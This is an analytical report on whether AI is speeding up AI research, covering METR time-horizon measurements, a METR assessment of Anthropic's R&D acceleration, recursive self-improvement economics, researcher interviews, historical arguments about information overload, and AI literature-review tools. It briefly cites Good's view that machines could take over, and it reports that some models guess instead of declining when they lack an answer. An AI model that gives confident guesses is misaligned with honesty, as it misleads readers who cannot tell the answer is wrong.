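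The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore automate some long tasks completely while AI was still useless for others of the same length.

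### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's tasks were too easy for the best models by the spring of 2026. Its January set had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of how long a task must be for its success rate to fall to 50%. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on this set was unreliable.

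Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added harder tasks in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If this continued, the best models would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in early 2028. Chan and colleagues report similar extrapolations, in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

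Longer tasks are hard to calibrate because each attempt at a 27-hour task takes a human specialist more than three working days and may fail. When nobody succeeds at a task, METR has to estimate the time in another way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual time horizons, such as 27 hours, are much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

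This analysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones, and the measured doubling time would be wrong.

Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may help explain why, in Anthropic's list of results, Claude's time horizon grew more than 20-fold in the year from March 2024, from about 4 minutes to an hour and a half, but only 8-fold in the following year, to 12 hours. The finding doesn't cast doubt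 on the recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length.

A larger problem is that much research can't be checked automatically. METR's November update includes some tasks that people have to score. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too. But nobody can express that improvement as a time horizon with much confidence, so the curve is now most reliable for the kind of work that AI companies have found easiest to automate.

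### How much faster is AI progress?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure how all this affects progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

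The estimate that the pace of progress has doubled comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, or because its models' earlier scores were too low. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

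The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was around when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more training by trial and error. At that point, Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. A new training method can evidently speed up progress as much as METR thinks AI has since. METR also acknowledges that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the measures that had accelerated were mostly in programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not be general.

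If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.

AI capabilities grow because companies use more computing power for training and because better software gets more out of it. If each contributed half of past progress, the rate of software progress has to triple for overall progress to double while computing power for training grows at its old rate. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and the computing power for experiments is fixed, tripling the rate of software progress takes 3², or 9, times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate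 to about 10.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more than a tenfold increase in staff. It is as if every researcher could do ten days' work each day, including the thinking and reading. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to the estimate.

However, researchers disagree about how much more productive staff must become to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated earlier in the year that they would need to be about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that 5 times would be enough, and doubts that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive.

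| Speed-up of researchers' labour that would double AI progress | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| Cotra | about 10 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times |

A reported tenfold speed-up could therefore mean that progress had more than doubled or had barely changed. Surveys of researchers can't establish which is true until someone measures how labour and computing combine. Whitfill and Wu could not determine this from spending data.

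### When would the gains compound?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes it, a company crosses this threshold when its progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors this autumn that it might meet the threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

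Doubling the pace once is much easier than starting an intelligence explosion. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, separate a system from the "improver" that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. They write each round as

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k))

where X(k) is the thing to be improved in round k, I(k) is the improver and Φ(k) is the feedback that guides it. If the same improver does the work in every round, the system may get better for a while, but its ability to find further improvements doesn't grow. Liu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for the case in which the improver gets better as well.

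A model could become much better at fixing software, for example, without becoming better at inventing training methods. Liu and colleagues warn that gains in one round don't guarantee gains in the next. Bad feedback can lead a system to make harmful changes, and these errors can build up over many rounds. Models that correct their own answers without outside evidence sometimes make them worse.

Because ideas get harder to find, AI that speeds up AI research has to keep getting better fast enough to sustain the faster progress. Suppose that a company's research staff and its computing for experiments have both been doubling every year, that the two are equally important, and that software has improved at a steady rate as a result. To keep software improving at twice that rate, the company would need its total research input to quadruple every year. If computing still only doubled, the labour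 input would have to grow eightfold each year. If the number of people also doubled, AI would have to multiply each person's productivity by another four every year. AI that made each person ten times as productive today would have to make them 40 times as productive in a year and 160 times in two years to stop progress from falling back towards its old pace.

The speed-up has to grow faster than this for progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times in March and about 12 times by the autumn. It therefore tripled in roughly seven months by their estimates, which is more than the factor of 2.2 that the example requires. But the estimates are too rough to show that the company has passed the threshold, because one came from a poll and the other from informal reports, and both depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI.

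Chan and colleagues judge that the gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. They base this on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. To find out how close AI companies are, outsiders would need to know how each one divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which companies rarely publish.

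Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Most of the METR study's evidence on this point is secret, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published by Field, Douglas and Krueger in March 2026, is the most detailed recent account of researchers' views. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and another four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

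The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what milestones would be signs of one, whether companies would keep their best research models to themselves, and what the risks were. They defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually sustains itself without people, a stricter definition than one that only requires years of progress to happen in months.

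The participants largely agreed about the first steps. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping programmers to doing research autonomously, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

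The researchers disagreed most about what it would take to get from current AI to automated research. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. One doctoral student argued that language models would not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

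Field and colleagues trace the split partly to experience. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions about AI's limits fail every couple of years, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss an intelligence explosion. Academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, in which a researcher who raised the subject might look like a crackpot. The split also arises because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and because the companies want to impress investors.

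We can't infer from these numbers what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants, and only one in seven of those invited took part. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before most of the changes that Anthropic and METR have measured. One company researcher suggested then that AI's time horizon might have to double five more times to reach 40 hours. About fifteen months later, METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks.

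The newest forecasts come from individuals, several of whom expect change very soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, says that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until AI can improve itself without people, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In June, Anthropic was more cautious. It thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do most of the work while people still set the direction, and it considered a stall unlikely.

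Some academics remain unimpressed. In a post quoted by Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine that progress might or might not speed up, but that he saw no sign of a singularity, meaning a sudden break. Both were responding to Anthropic's June figures, which mostly covered code and staff productivity. METR's later estimate is harder to dismiss as hype because it concerns the models' performance and comes from outside the company.

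Two interviewees described advances that might change sceptics' minds. The doctoral student who doubted that AI could have great ideas said an AI-invented training method that worked on a 30-billion-parameter model would be a convincing milestone, and expected AI to make contributions of that kind within a year or two. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on.

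## Does humanity need stronger minds to cope with the growth of knowledge?

If self-improving AI stalls, people will have to manage the growth of knowledge with roughly the minds they have now. Some writers have argued that people can't do this, and that the information explosion will eventually make some kind of intelligence explosion necessary. Vinge assumed this in his remark about a glut of unabsorbed riches. Others gave reasons, and researchers have since measured many of the quantities those reasons depend on.

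### Bush, Good and Lem

Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of about six thousand American scientists during the Second World War. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) described a growing mountain of research and investigators who had no time to grasp the findings of thousands of colleagues, let alone remember them. He wrote that specialisation was becoming more necessary, and that attempts to connect the specialities were superficial as a result. He thought publication had grown "far beyond our present ability to make real use of the record", though he didn't think scientists published too much, given the range of their interests.

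Bush thought the main difficulty was finding things. A scholar who can find only one useful item a week will fall behind, however many good ideas the library holds. He blamed indexes that file each item in a single place, so that readers must start again for each new item. His remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. Its user could link any two items permanently, build long trails of links, return to them years later and copy them for a friend. Bush expected a new profession of "trail blazers" to lay useful paths through the common record, but he saw no mechanical substitute for mature thought. The memex was a proposal for augmentation, and Bush didn't think that solving the problem would take a stronger mind.

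Good's claim that human survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine is much stronger, but he hardly defends it. He adds only that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve social problems, including those created by "microbes and men". He doesn't explain which danger would otherwise kill everyone or why ordinary intelligence couldn't deal with it. His limit of ten million statements in a lifetime comes from a passage about memory and isn't a premise for this claim. He says there that a machine could already store that much but couldn't yet recall it as easily as a person does.

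In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat tries to supply the missing reasons. He suggests that Good was thinking of threats such as the nuclear arms race, and remembered how an early computer had helped to defeat Germany. This is plausible, but it is a guess. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when Good was in his eighties. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The two views are compatible, since people could need such a machine and still be unable to control it. But Good argued for each only briefly, so neither deserves much weight as evidence.

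The Polish writer Stanisław Lem gave the fullest argument, in a part of *Summa Technologiae* (1964) called "A Megabyte Bomb". Lem treated science as a channel that carries information from nature to civilisation, with each scientist adding some capacity. Discoveries raise new questions, which require more scientists, who make more discoveries. He calculated that if the number of scientists kept growing as it had, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, so growth had to slow. He expected the slowdown to begin in thirty to seventy years, between 1994 and 2034. Beyond this "information barrier", there would be too few scientists to study everything worth studying.

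Lem pointed out that a society can't simply respond by dropping the least useful research, because nobody knows in advance which research that is. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys half the tickets instead of all of them might win nothing important. Governments were already facing such choices. Bernal and Mackay (1966) noted that US federal spending on research and development had been doubling every four years, which couldn't last, so even the richest country would have to choose between expensive projects.

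Lem described three possible outcomes, as if civilisation were playing a game against nature:

- Civilisation wins if it can build channels of any capacity. Lem thought that an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number can't grow forever either. A real win would take machines far more intelligent than scientists, or some way to extract knowledge from nature without any brain, much as evolution does.
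- It draws if it shuts itself inside an artificial world of its own making, where it can control how much new information it has to handle.
- It loses if it gives up one field of research after another. It might then master space travel but have no defence against an epidemic.

Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) finds it paradoxical that people must hand over their agency to stronger minds to keep control of their fate. Lem was a little less categorical. He denied predicting the fall of civilisation, and he expected science to keep growing after the barrier, only more slowly. But he thought both a win and a draw would require thinking machines of some kind.

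### The argument in numbers

The argument has three premises: knowledge grows exponentially, the amount one person can take in is roughly fixed, and the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. The conclusion is that unaided people will eventually be unable to use what they discover.

Suppose a field has 400 researchers and publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which each researcher can read 250. The number of papers published each year doubles every 14 years. The last two columns show how many researchers read the average paper, first if the number of researchers doubles too and then if it stays at 400.

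| Year | Papers per year | Share one researcher can read | Readings per paper, growing workforce | Readings per paper, fixed workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 25% | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 2,000 | 12.5% | 100 | 50 |
| 28 | 4,000 | 6.3% | 100 | 25 |
| 56 | 16,000 | 1.6% | 100 | 6.3 |
| 98 | 128,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 0.8 |

The share of a field's papers that each researcher can read shrinks at the same rate whether or not the workforce grows. Someone who could once read a quarter of them can read only one in 512 after 98 years. But as long as the workforce grows as fast as the literature, the average paper has as many readers as before, so the field as a whole can still keep track of its work.

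The figures in the fixed-workforce column would also be impossible if people wrote all the papers. By year 98, each of the 400 researchers would have to write 320 papers a year, which is more than they can read. Human authors are also the readers, so if the number of researchers stops growing, the number of new papers per year must soon level off. The total stock of papers would still grow, but linearly. Lem's barrier would therefore look more like a slowdown than a flood, unless machines also began to write papers.

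### Is knowledge growing exponentially?

The number of publications has certainly been growing. The science historian Derek de Solla Price did the best-known early work on this. In *The Chicago lectures*, he estimated that the number of scientific journals had grown by 5% a year since the seventeenth century, or about tenfold every 50 years. He knew that this couldn't continue. By his reckoning, science had already grown by five factors of ten, and he calculated in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*) that two more would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. A longer extract in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* shows that he thought the slowdown might have begun already, with science reaching its mature size after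 250 years of rapid growth.

It hadn't. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of publications up to 2018. Over the whole period since the seventeenth century, the literature grew by 4.1% a year and doubled every 17.3 years, but the pace varied:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
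| 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

At the latest rate, the literature grew about 15-fold between 1963 and 2018. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the hundredfold growth that Price thought impossible. Bornmann and colleagues found that an S-curve fitted the literature as a whole worse than a simple exponential did, but fitted the physical and technical sciences slightly better. Even a good fit may not continue, as the doomsday equation for population shows.

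Papers are also a poor measure of knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that more papers may not mean more usable knowledge, partly because researchers can split one result across several papers. *Plea to publish less* (Singh, 2022) cites research which found that the number of papers grew exponentially in the twentieth century but the number of new ideas grew only linearly. In *You Know Too Much* (2007), the physicist Seth Lloyd called most of the collection junk. Lem thought that the number of discoveries doubled every thirty years while the number of scientists doubled every ten. Bloom and his colleagues' work on falling research productivity also suggests that discoveries grow more slowly than research effort.

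If new ideas grow linearly, the first premise is false in the sense that matters, because only the amount to read is growing exponentially. People would then need better filters more than bigger minds. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, because ideas are far harder to count than papers. Filtering also takes work, since somebody has to look at a bad paper before rejecting it.

### Can the number of readers keep up?

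For most of the twentieth century, the number of scientists grew at least as fast as the number of papers. Bornmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that scientists were publishing no more than their predecessors had, and mostly less, so the literature grew because there were more scientists. *The Memory of Science* (2016) similarly found that papers grew by about 4% a year between 1997 and 2012, while the number of researchers grew by 4% to 6%. These findings match the column of the table in which the average paper keeps its readers.

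That may have changed. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro et al., 2024) found that the two main databases indexed about 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, or 6.6% growth a year, while the number of scientists grew little if at all. If the number of scientists didn't grow, there were about a third fewer potential readers and referees per article in 2022 than in 2016.

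But much of this growth seems to come from incentives. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, and publishers that charge authors a fee for each article earn more by accepting more. Some of these publishers expanded through special issues with unusually quick reviews. Funders could relieve this kind of strain without anyone becoming more intelligent, by rewarding fewer, better papers. Elsewhere, according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), authors wait longer for a first decision than they did decades ago, despite electronic submission, and conservation biologists in one survey reported a median wait of 14 weeks but considered six reasonable.

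In *We've got issues* (2024), a talk on the same research, Hanson and colleagues said that the number of scientists "has hit a limit". This looks too strong. UNESCO's 2021 science report counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or roughly one person in 860, and about 14% more than four years earlier. Even if their number grew by 4% a year and the population stayed the same, it would take more than a century for one person in ten to be a researcher. Money and training will probably run short long before people do. The third premise is true, but it doesn't describe the present, and Lem's window for the slowdown ends in 2034.

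### Longer training and slower turnover

Even with plenty of colleagues, each researcher must learn enough to reach the frontier of their field. In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge and argued that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study for longer or learn a narrower field and work in teams. In American patent data, he found that each decade the age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and teams grew by about 17%. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, and didn't make up the lost time when they were older.

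This is the best evidence that growing knowledge hampers minds whose abilities stay fixed. Some of the delay could have other causes, such as longer degrees and scarcer jobs. If the burden of knowledge explains all of it, then over a century it has shortened a forty-year career by eight years, or a fifth. That is a large loss, but it happened gradually, and larger teams make up for part of it.

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans suggest that new ideas struggle to get attention in large fields, a problem that more researchers could make worse. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. The same papers also stayed among the most cited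 for longer in large fields. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on work that everyone already knows.

If the study is right, a growing workforce is not enough, because every paper could have its 100 readers and the field could still fail to agree on which new papers matter. But the study can't fully separate the effect of a field's size from that of its age. Large fields are often mature, so their main results are settled and there is less reason for them to change. Researchers also cite famous papers out of habit, without having read them recently.

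The most widely reported sign of trouble is also the most disputed. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, scored 45 million papers by whether later work cited them instead of the older work they built on. The score is

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means the paper completely replaced its predecessors, and −1 means it only reinforced them. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

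Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only its references. The score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. If the database is missing the paper's list of references, all 80 papers that cite the new paper are counted as citing only it, the other 120 aren't counted, and the score is 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) found many records with no references, though most of the original documents had them. A plotting error had hidden these records. Because they become rarer over time, the average score falls even if science doesn't change, and Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to them.

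Park and his colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains when they leave these records out. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain. Their original paper also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year had stayed nearly constant, so the average fell partly because the number of less disruptive papers grew. Neither result shows that people have become less able to make or recognise major discoveries.

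### How much can one person take in?

American scientists may have reached the limit of how much they can read. In surveys by the information scientist Carol Tenopir and her colleagues, the number of articles they reported reading each month rose for decades, reaching 27 in 2005, then fell to about 22 in 2012. They spent a little over half an hour on each.

More information also doesn't reliably improve judgement. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic, eight professional handicappers predicted the winners of horse races using 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts about each horse. They were right about 17% of the time with 5 facts and no more often with 40, but their average confidence rose from 19% to 31%. Eight people is a tiny sample. The review *The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) describes a pattern common to several fields, in which decisions improve with more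 information up to a point, then get worse.

That point varies between people and tasks. In an experiment from 2000, shoppers who saw 24 kinds of jam were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw six. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on having too many options and found an average effect close to zero, with some studies showing harm and others a benefit. How the options are arranged and how well people know what they want seem to matter a great deal, and both can change without any change in the brain.

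Good's own paper gives a further reason to doubt that capacity is fixed in the way the argument requires. He proposed that the purpose of meaning is economy. If a fact can be worded in a hundred ways, remembering its meaning instead of every wording saves a factor of 100 in storage, and a factor of 10,000 in storing the associations between pairs of facts. Theories can save even more. James Clerk Maxwell's equations combined separate laws of electricity, magnetism and light into one short set, and a student who learns them doesn't need to repeat the decades of experiments behind them. Even if a person is limited to ten million statements, the amount each statement covers isn't fixed.

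### Earlier floods of books

Scholars have complained of information overload for centuries. Hanson and colleagues trace the complaint back to Ibn Khaldun, the North African historian who died in 1406, before Europe had printed books. In *Too Much to Know* (2010), the historian Ann Blair describes the anxiety that followed printing. The Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained in 1545 of the confusing and harmful abundance of books. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome.

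Blair shows that scholars responded by inventing or improving ways to avoid reading everything. Gessner made his complaint in a catalogue of about 10,000 works. Others compiled alphabetical indexes, collections of excerpts, dictionaries and encyclopaedias, and many kept notes under headings so they could find passages again. Later scholars added journals that reviewed new books. None of this required stronger minds. Critics at the time did worry, however, that readers of digests would stop reading the originals.

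The digests also tended to grow too long. One compilation of 1631 ran to about 10 million words. Price noticed the same problem in science. Journals of abstracts first appeared around 1830, when there were about 300 journals to summarise, and by about 1950 there were 300 journals of abstracts. Each solution worked for a while, and then another had to be added. Early modern scholars also had more time to adapt than scholars do now, since the literature doubled every 24.5 years before 1809 and now doubles every 14.

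Specialisation has adapted more smoothly, because a growing field can keep dividing. Price (1965) found that recent papers cite one another in clumps, which seemed to correspond to groups of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. He identified these groups with "invisible colleges", informal networks of researchers who follow one another's work. If each of 100 authors writes two or three papers a year, a member has 200 to 300 to read, close to the 264 a year that American scientists reported reading in 2012. Science could grow 15-fold by having 15 times as many groups, without anyone having to read more. Connections between the groups would suffer, as Bush warned.

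### When a whole society fails to keep up

No doctor can keep up with medical research alone, but the profession could by dividing the work. In 2004, Brian Alper and colleagues estimated that journals published about 7,300 articles relevant to primary care each month, and that a doctor trained in evaluating research would need 627.5 hours to assess them, or about 29 hours every weekday. Four people working full time could do this and send every other doctor a summary.

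A society fails when nobody does that job, or when nobody acts on the result. Bush's example was Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on the laws of heredity, whose importance biologists recognised only in 1900. Bush blamed the delay on the paper not reaching the few people able to build on it. But the growth rates that Bornmann and colleagues measured imply that the literature of 1866 was about a twenty-fourth the size of the literature Bush complained about in 1945. Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist, corresponded with Mendel about his experiments and still missed their significance. Mendel's work was therefore neglected more because scientists weren't ready to understand it than because there were too many papers.

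Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks are a better example. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the trials of one such drug, streptokinase, in order of completion. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients were enough to show that it reduced deaths. Researchers ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, up to 1988, which barely changed the result. The evidence existed for about fifteen years before medicine fully accepted it, and many patients in the later trials didn't get the drug. Doctors had reasons for caution, since the early trials were small and the drug could cause bleeding. But combining the results took only ordinary statistics, and in 1993 researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration to do this routinely across medicine.

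Connections between specialities are harder to find because nobody knows to look for them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of papers whose authors hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily, and the other that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, had unusually thick blood. Swanson found the connection through library searches and careful reading, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

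These cases suggest that societies lose knowledge mainly because too few people have the job of combining it, which is a reason to pay for more reviewers and better search tools. They don't show that people need stronger minds, but they can't rule it out either, because ordinary people eventually noticed all of these failures. Swanson connected two literatures, but a discovery that required someone to understand ten fields at once might be beyond any team, and historians would find no trace that it had been missed. Stronger minds might therefore discover a great deal that people never will. That would make them useful, but it wouldn't establish Good and Lem's claim that civilisation couldn't do without them.

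Lem's own reasoning makes this stronger claim hard to defend. He dismissed artificial scientists as a permanent solution because their number can't grow forever, but any machine, however intelligent, also has a finite capacity, which endless exponential growth of knowledge would eventually exceed. Every civilisation must therefore at some point choose what to study and what to leave alone, though stronger minds could delay that choice and might make it more wisely.

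## Do today's AI tools ease the overload or add to it?

Medicine took about fifteen years to accept the evidence on streptokinase, partly because hardly anyone had the job of combining the trials' results. AI tools can now do much of this job, and they can be useful without being more intelligent than a good human reviewer. But these tools also help researchers write papers faster, which leaves everyone with more to read.

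### Finding and combining papers

Systematic reviewers begin with a broad database search that may return thousands of papers. They screen these for relevance, extract the results and combine them. In 2025, Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for screening and extraction, against the usual method of two people working independently. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for the human pairs. Both methods wrongly kept about 2% of the irrelevant ones. Otto-SR also extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for people. The team then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimated would have taken people about 12 years of work.

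Language models do much worse when they have to find the papers themselves. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which three models missed more than 60% of the relevant literature on a topic. Otto-SR had an easier task because it started with a list of candidate papers. A missing paper is harder to notice than a false statement, since nothing in the answer points to it. Using several models may not help much. If three models each found 40% of the papers and their misses were independent, together they would find 78%, but models trained on similar text probably miss the same obscure papers.

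Many research tools therefore search a library before they answer. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the nonprofit institute Ai2, searches 45 million open-access papers, ranks the passages it finds, drafts an answer from the best ones and revises the draft. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* (2026), the tool's citations are about as accurate as those of human experts, whereas GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, invented 78% to 90% of its citations.

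Nature Asia (2026) reports that expert judges found OpenScholar's answers more helpful than those written by other experts around 50% to 70% of the time. Length may explain part of this, since answers from two versions of the system averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. OpenScholar's developers say that such systems can't fully automate literature reviews.

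One reason is that a real citation may not support the claim next to it, so readers have to check each claim separately, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Researchers measure this kind of support with a score called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) reports that its best configuration scored 58.7% and 61.4% on two sets of scientific questions. The score combines the share of citations that support their claims with the share of claims that have adequate support. If the two shares were equal, about four claims in ten would lack adequate support. The test used software to grade answers written by GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better.

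Checking an AI review properly can take a lot of work. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, two experts compared three AI syntheses with a manual review of 102 articles and gave 300 ratings. One expert also checked every quotation in two of the syntheses against the original papers, but in the third checked only those in the first two of ten themes. The AI tools also had human help, because their instructions listed the ten themes, four of which reflected problems that the manual review had already identified.

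### What happens when a model doesn't know

If a model guesses instead of declining to answer, the reader may never find out, and so may not know to look elsewhere. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found very large differences between models on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions that it can't answer correctly.

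The last three columns assume that each model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. The models' real scores differ, so these columns show only the effect of guessing.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 18 | 12 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 15 | 15 | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 3 | 27 | 5% |
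| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 | 29 | 2% |

With the same knowledge, the model that guesses most gives about fifteen times as many wrong answers as the one that guesses least. A tool that can look up the relevant paper should need to guess less, so these rates don't apply directly to literature search. But they suggest that developers can make models much better at declining to answer, and that the most capable model isn't necessarily the best filter.

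### Helping groups decide

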